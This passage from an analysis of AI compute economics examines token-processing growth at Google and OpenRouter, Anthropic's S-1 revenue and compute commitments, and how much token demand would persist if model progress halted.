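Google publishes the longest series of token counts. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), its products and services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024, about 480 trillion a year later, and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The count rose 49-fold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second. The developer service, through which outside companies pay to use Google's models, processed about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, or about a quarter of the total if the total includes this traffic.

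The other three quarters would come mostly from Google's own products. Epoch AI attributes much of Google's volume to the AI summaries in Google Search. Google decides where to show these summaries, so the growth partly reflects its own choices and is weak evidence of what customers would pay for.

By the third quarter, the developer service was processing about 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to *Resultados de Alphabet* (2026), ENTER.CO's report on the results of Google's parent company. The rise from 19 billion in May is consistent with that annual rate. Fourfold growth is only slightly faster than the 3.4-fold growth in supply that Epoch AI expects.

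Growth in the number of tokens Google processes may have slowed because demand is growing more slowly, in which case the shortage should ease. It may also have slowed because Google is short of chips, since it can't process more tokens than its capacity allows. These explanations call for opposite responses, and the length of the queue for capacity, or the number of requests Google turns away, would distinguish between them.

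OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, also publishes its traffic. Alderson cites a 50-fold rise, but he estimates that OpenRouter handles under 1% of the world's traffic, and xAI's free offers of Grok were inflating the numbers.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Until October 2026, outsiders could estimate the finances behind these tokens only from leaks. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as part of its plan to sell shares, becoming the first specialist developer of leading models to publish its accounts. OpenAI had filed only confidentially.

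| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3-fold |
| Training, research and internal use (estimated minimum) | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9-fold |

Demand was already strong while people were debating whether AI had hit a scaling wall. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than its $4.6 billion for all of 2025. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

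Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than the cost of serving customers, so it kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after those costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Tom's Hardware suggests that part of this improvement came from the shortage, because a company can't spend money on compute it doesn't have. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a surge in sales raises revenue per dollar of compute even if the models become no cheaper to run. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

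Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing costs fell in the third quarter. Total revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, but a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports an "additional" $5 billion in computing costs. The ratio can have fallen only if this came on top of the second quarter's roughly $5.5 billion, which would put the third quarter's computing costs near $10.5 billion and the ratio near $1.60.

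Run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, rose from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) points out that this is not the same as annual revenue. The increase was 14% in a month, or about 48% a quarter if sustained, almost exactly the third quarter's pace. At that rate revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, but growth was much faster in the second quarter, when revenue rose about 2.5-fold.

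Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to competition and possibly a summer lull. He says that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, Anthropic lost sales to other companies, and the slowdown is weak evidence about total demand for tokens.

Wider adoption accounts for much of Anthropic's growth. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year by the autumn, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. That more than twelvefold rise is close to the 15-fold rise in revenue between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. But some of these organisations may be existing customers who passed $100,000 by using Claude more heavily. Separating new customers from heavier use would require revenue figures for those who were already customers a year earlier.

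### Spending and limits on supply

Companies ordered compute as though demand would keep growing for years. Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease compute and infrastructure came to $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the total at $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months.

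Earlier estimates were lower because they counted different things. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported commitments of at least $518 billion in September, based on an earlier confidential draft, and MarketWatch later added up deals worth as much as $807 billion. Reuters said Anthropic would owe about 80% of the $518 billion even if it didn't use the compute.

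Anthropic can pay the near-term bills. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November listing and a private share sale raised about $107 billion, nearly all of which went to the company. Its ability to pay the later bills depends on growth. About half the total is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. At $1.60 of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $170 billion in annual revenue, twice its October run rate.

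Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, but its customers have made no comparable commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that they can leave at any time. Anthropic can, however, cancel its contract with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

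Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, more than double what it spent a year earlier, and kept its forecast for 2026 at $195–205 billion. The spending exceeded the cash coming in for the second quarter in a row, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of shares. Its cloud division, which rents computing power and sells chips, doubled its revenue and tripled its operating profit. These profits are evidence that other companies were paying heavily for compute, but not that they were earning a return on it. Alphabet said that searches in its AI Mode bring in less money than ordinary ones.

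Compute supply depends on memory and electricity as well as money. Memory limits the longest requests most, so a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips use would affect coding agents before search or chat. On 18 June the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, which adds to the cost of each new site.

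Suppliers may also fail to deliver. Anthropic warned investors that some of the companies building its capacity depend on borrowed money to buy chips, and that contracted compute may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. When demand exceeds what it has ordered, Anthropic buys compute at short notice, usually at a higher price. Spending commitments are therefore a poor guide to how many tokens the world can produce in 2027.

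### Demand that would survive a halt in progress

If models stopped improving tomorrow, demand for tokens would still grow for some time. Customers limited by quotas would use more if they could, and many people who could benefit from existing models haven't started using them. Newer chips and better software would keep lowering costs.

Smaller models could take over much of this work, as Epoch AI expects. Kimi K2.6, available by April 2026, scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to GPT-5's score in August 2025. Some tasks that needed the best available model in August could therefore run on a much cheaper one eight months later. If the best models stopped improving, this shift would still continue for a while as smaller models caught up with them.

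Programmers alone would not use the full capacity of the world's AI chips. If all 30 million software engineers used AI every day at the rate of Meta's staff, they would need about 350 million output tokens a second. If each spent up to Apple's limit, which would buy 5 million output tokens a day at Opus 4.7 prices, they would need about 1.7 billion a second. Existing Blackwell chips could already generate 6 billion a second with prompts of typical length for a coding agent. Using the remaining capacity would require longer prompts or demand from other professions or products such as search.

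Other demand depends on models continuing to improve. Customers would stop paying extra for the newest model if it were no better than the last one, and people would keep doing the tasks that current models can't. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint says these probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, and those laboratories would have much less reason to buy if Claude stopped improving.

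Training and research make up the largest part of compute demand that would be at risk if progress stopped. They took at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, although this share includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. If the company moved all of that compute to paying customers, it could serve about three and a half times as much usage. Recent sales imply that its revenue was growing 4.7-fold a year. If token use grew as fast, customers would fill the added capacity in about ten months. Without better models, sales would probably grow more slowly and the spare capacity would last longer. A halt in progress could therefore end the shortage well before customer demand stopped growing.

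To measure how much of its demand would continue without better models, Anthropic could track the token use of customers it had in early 2026 who stayed on the same model for the next six months. Any growth in their use would have come without a model upgrade.
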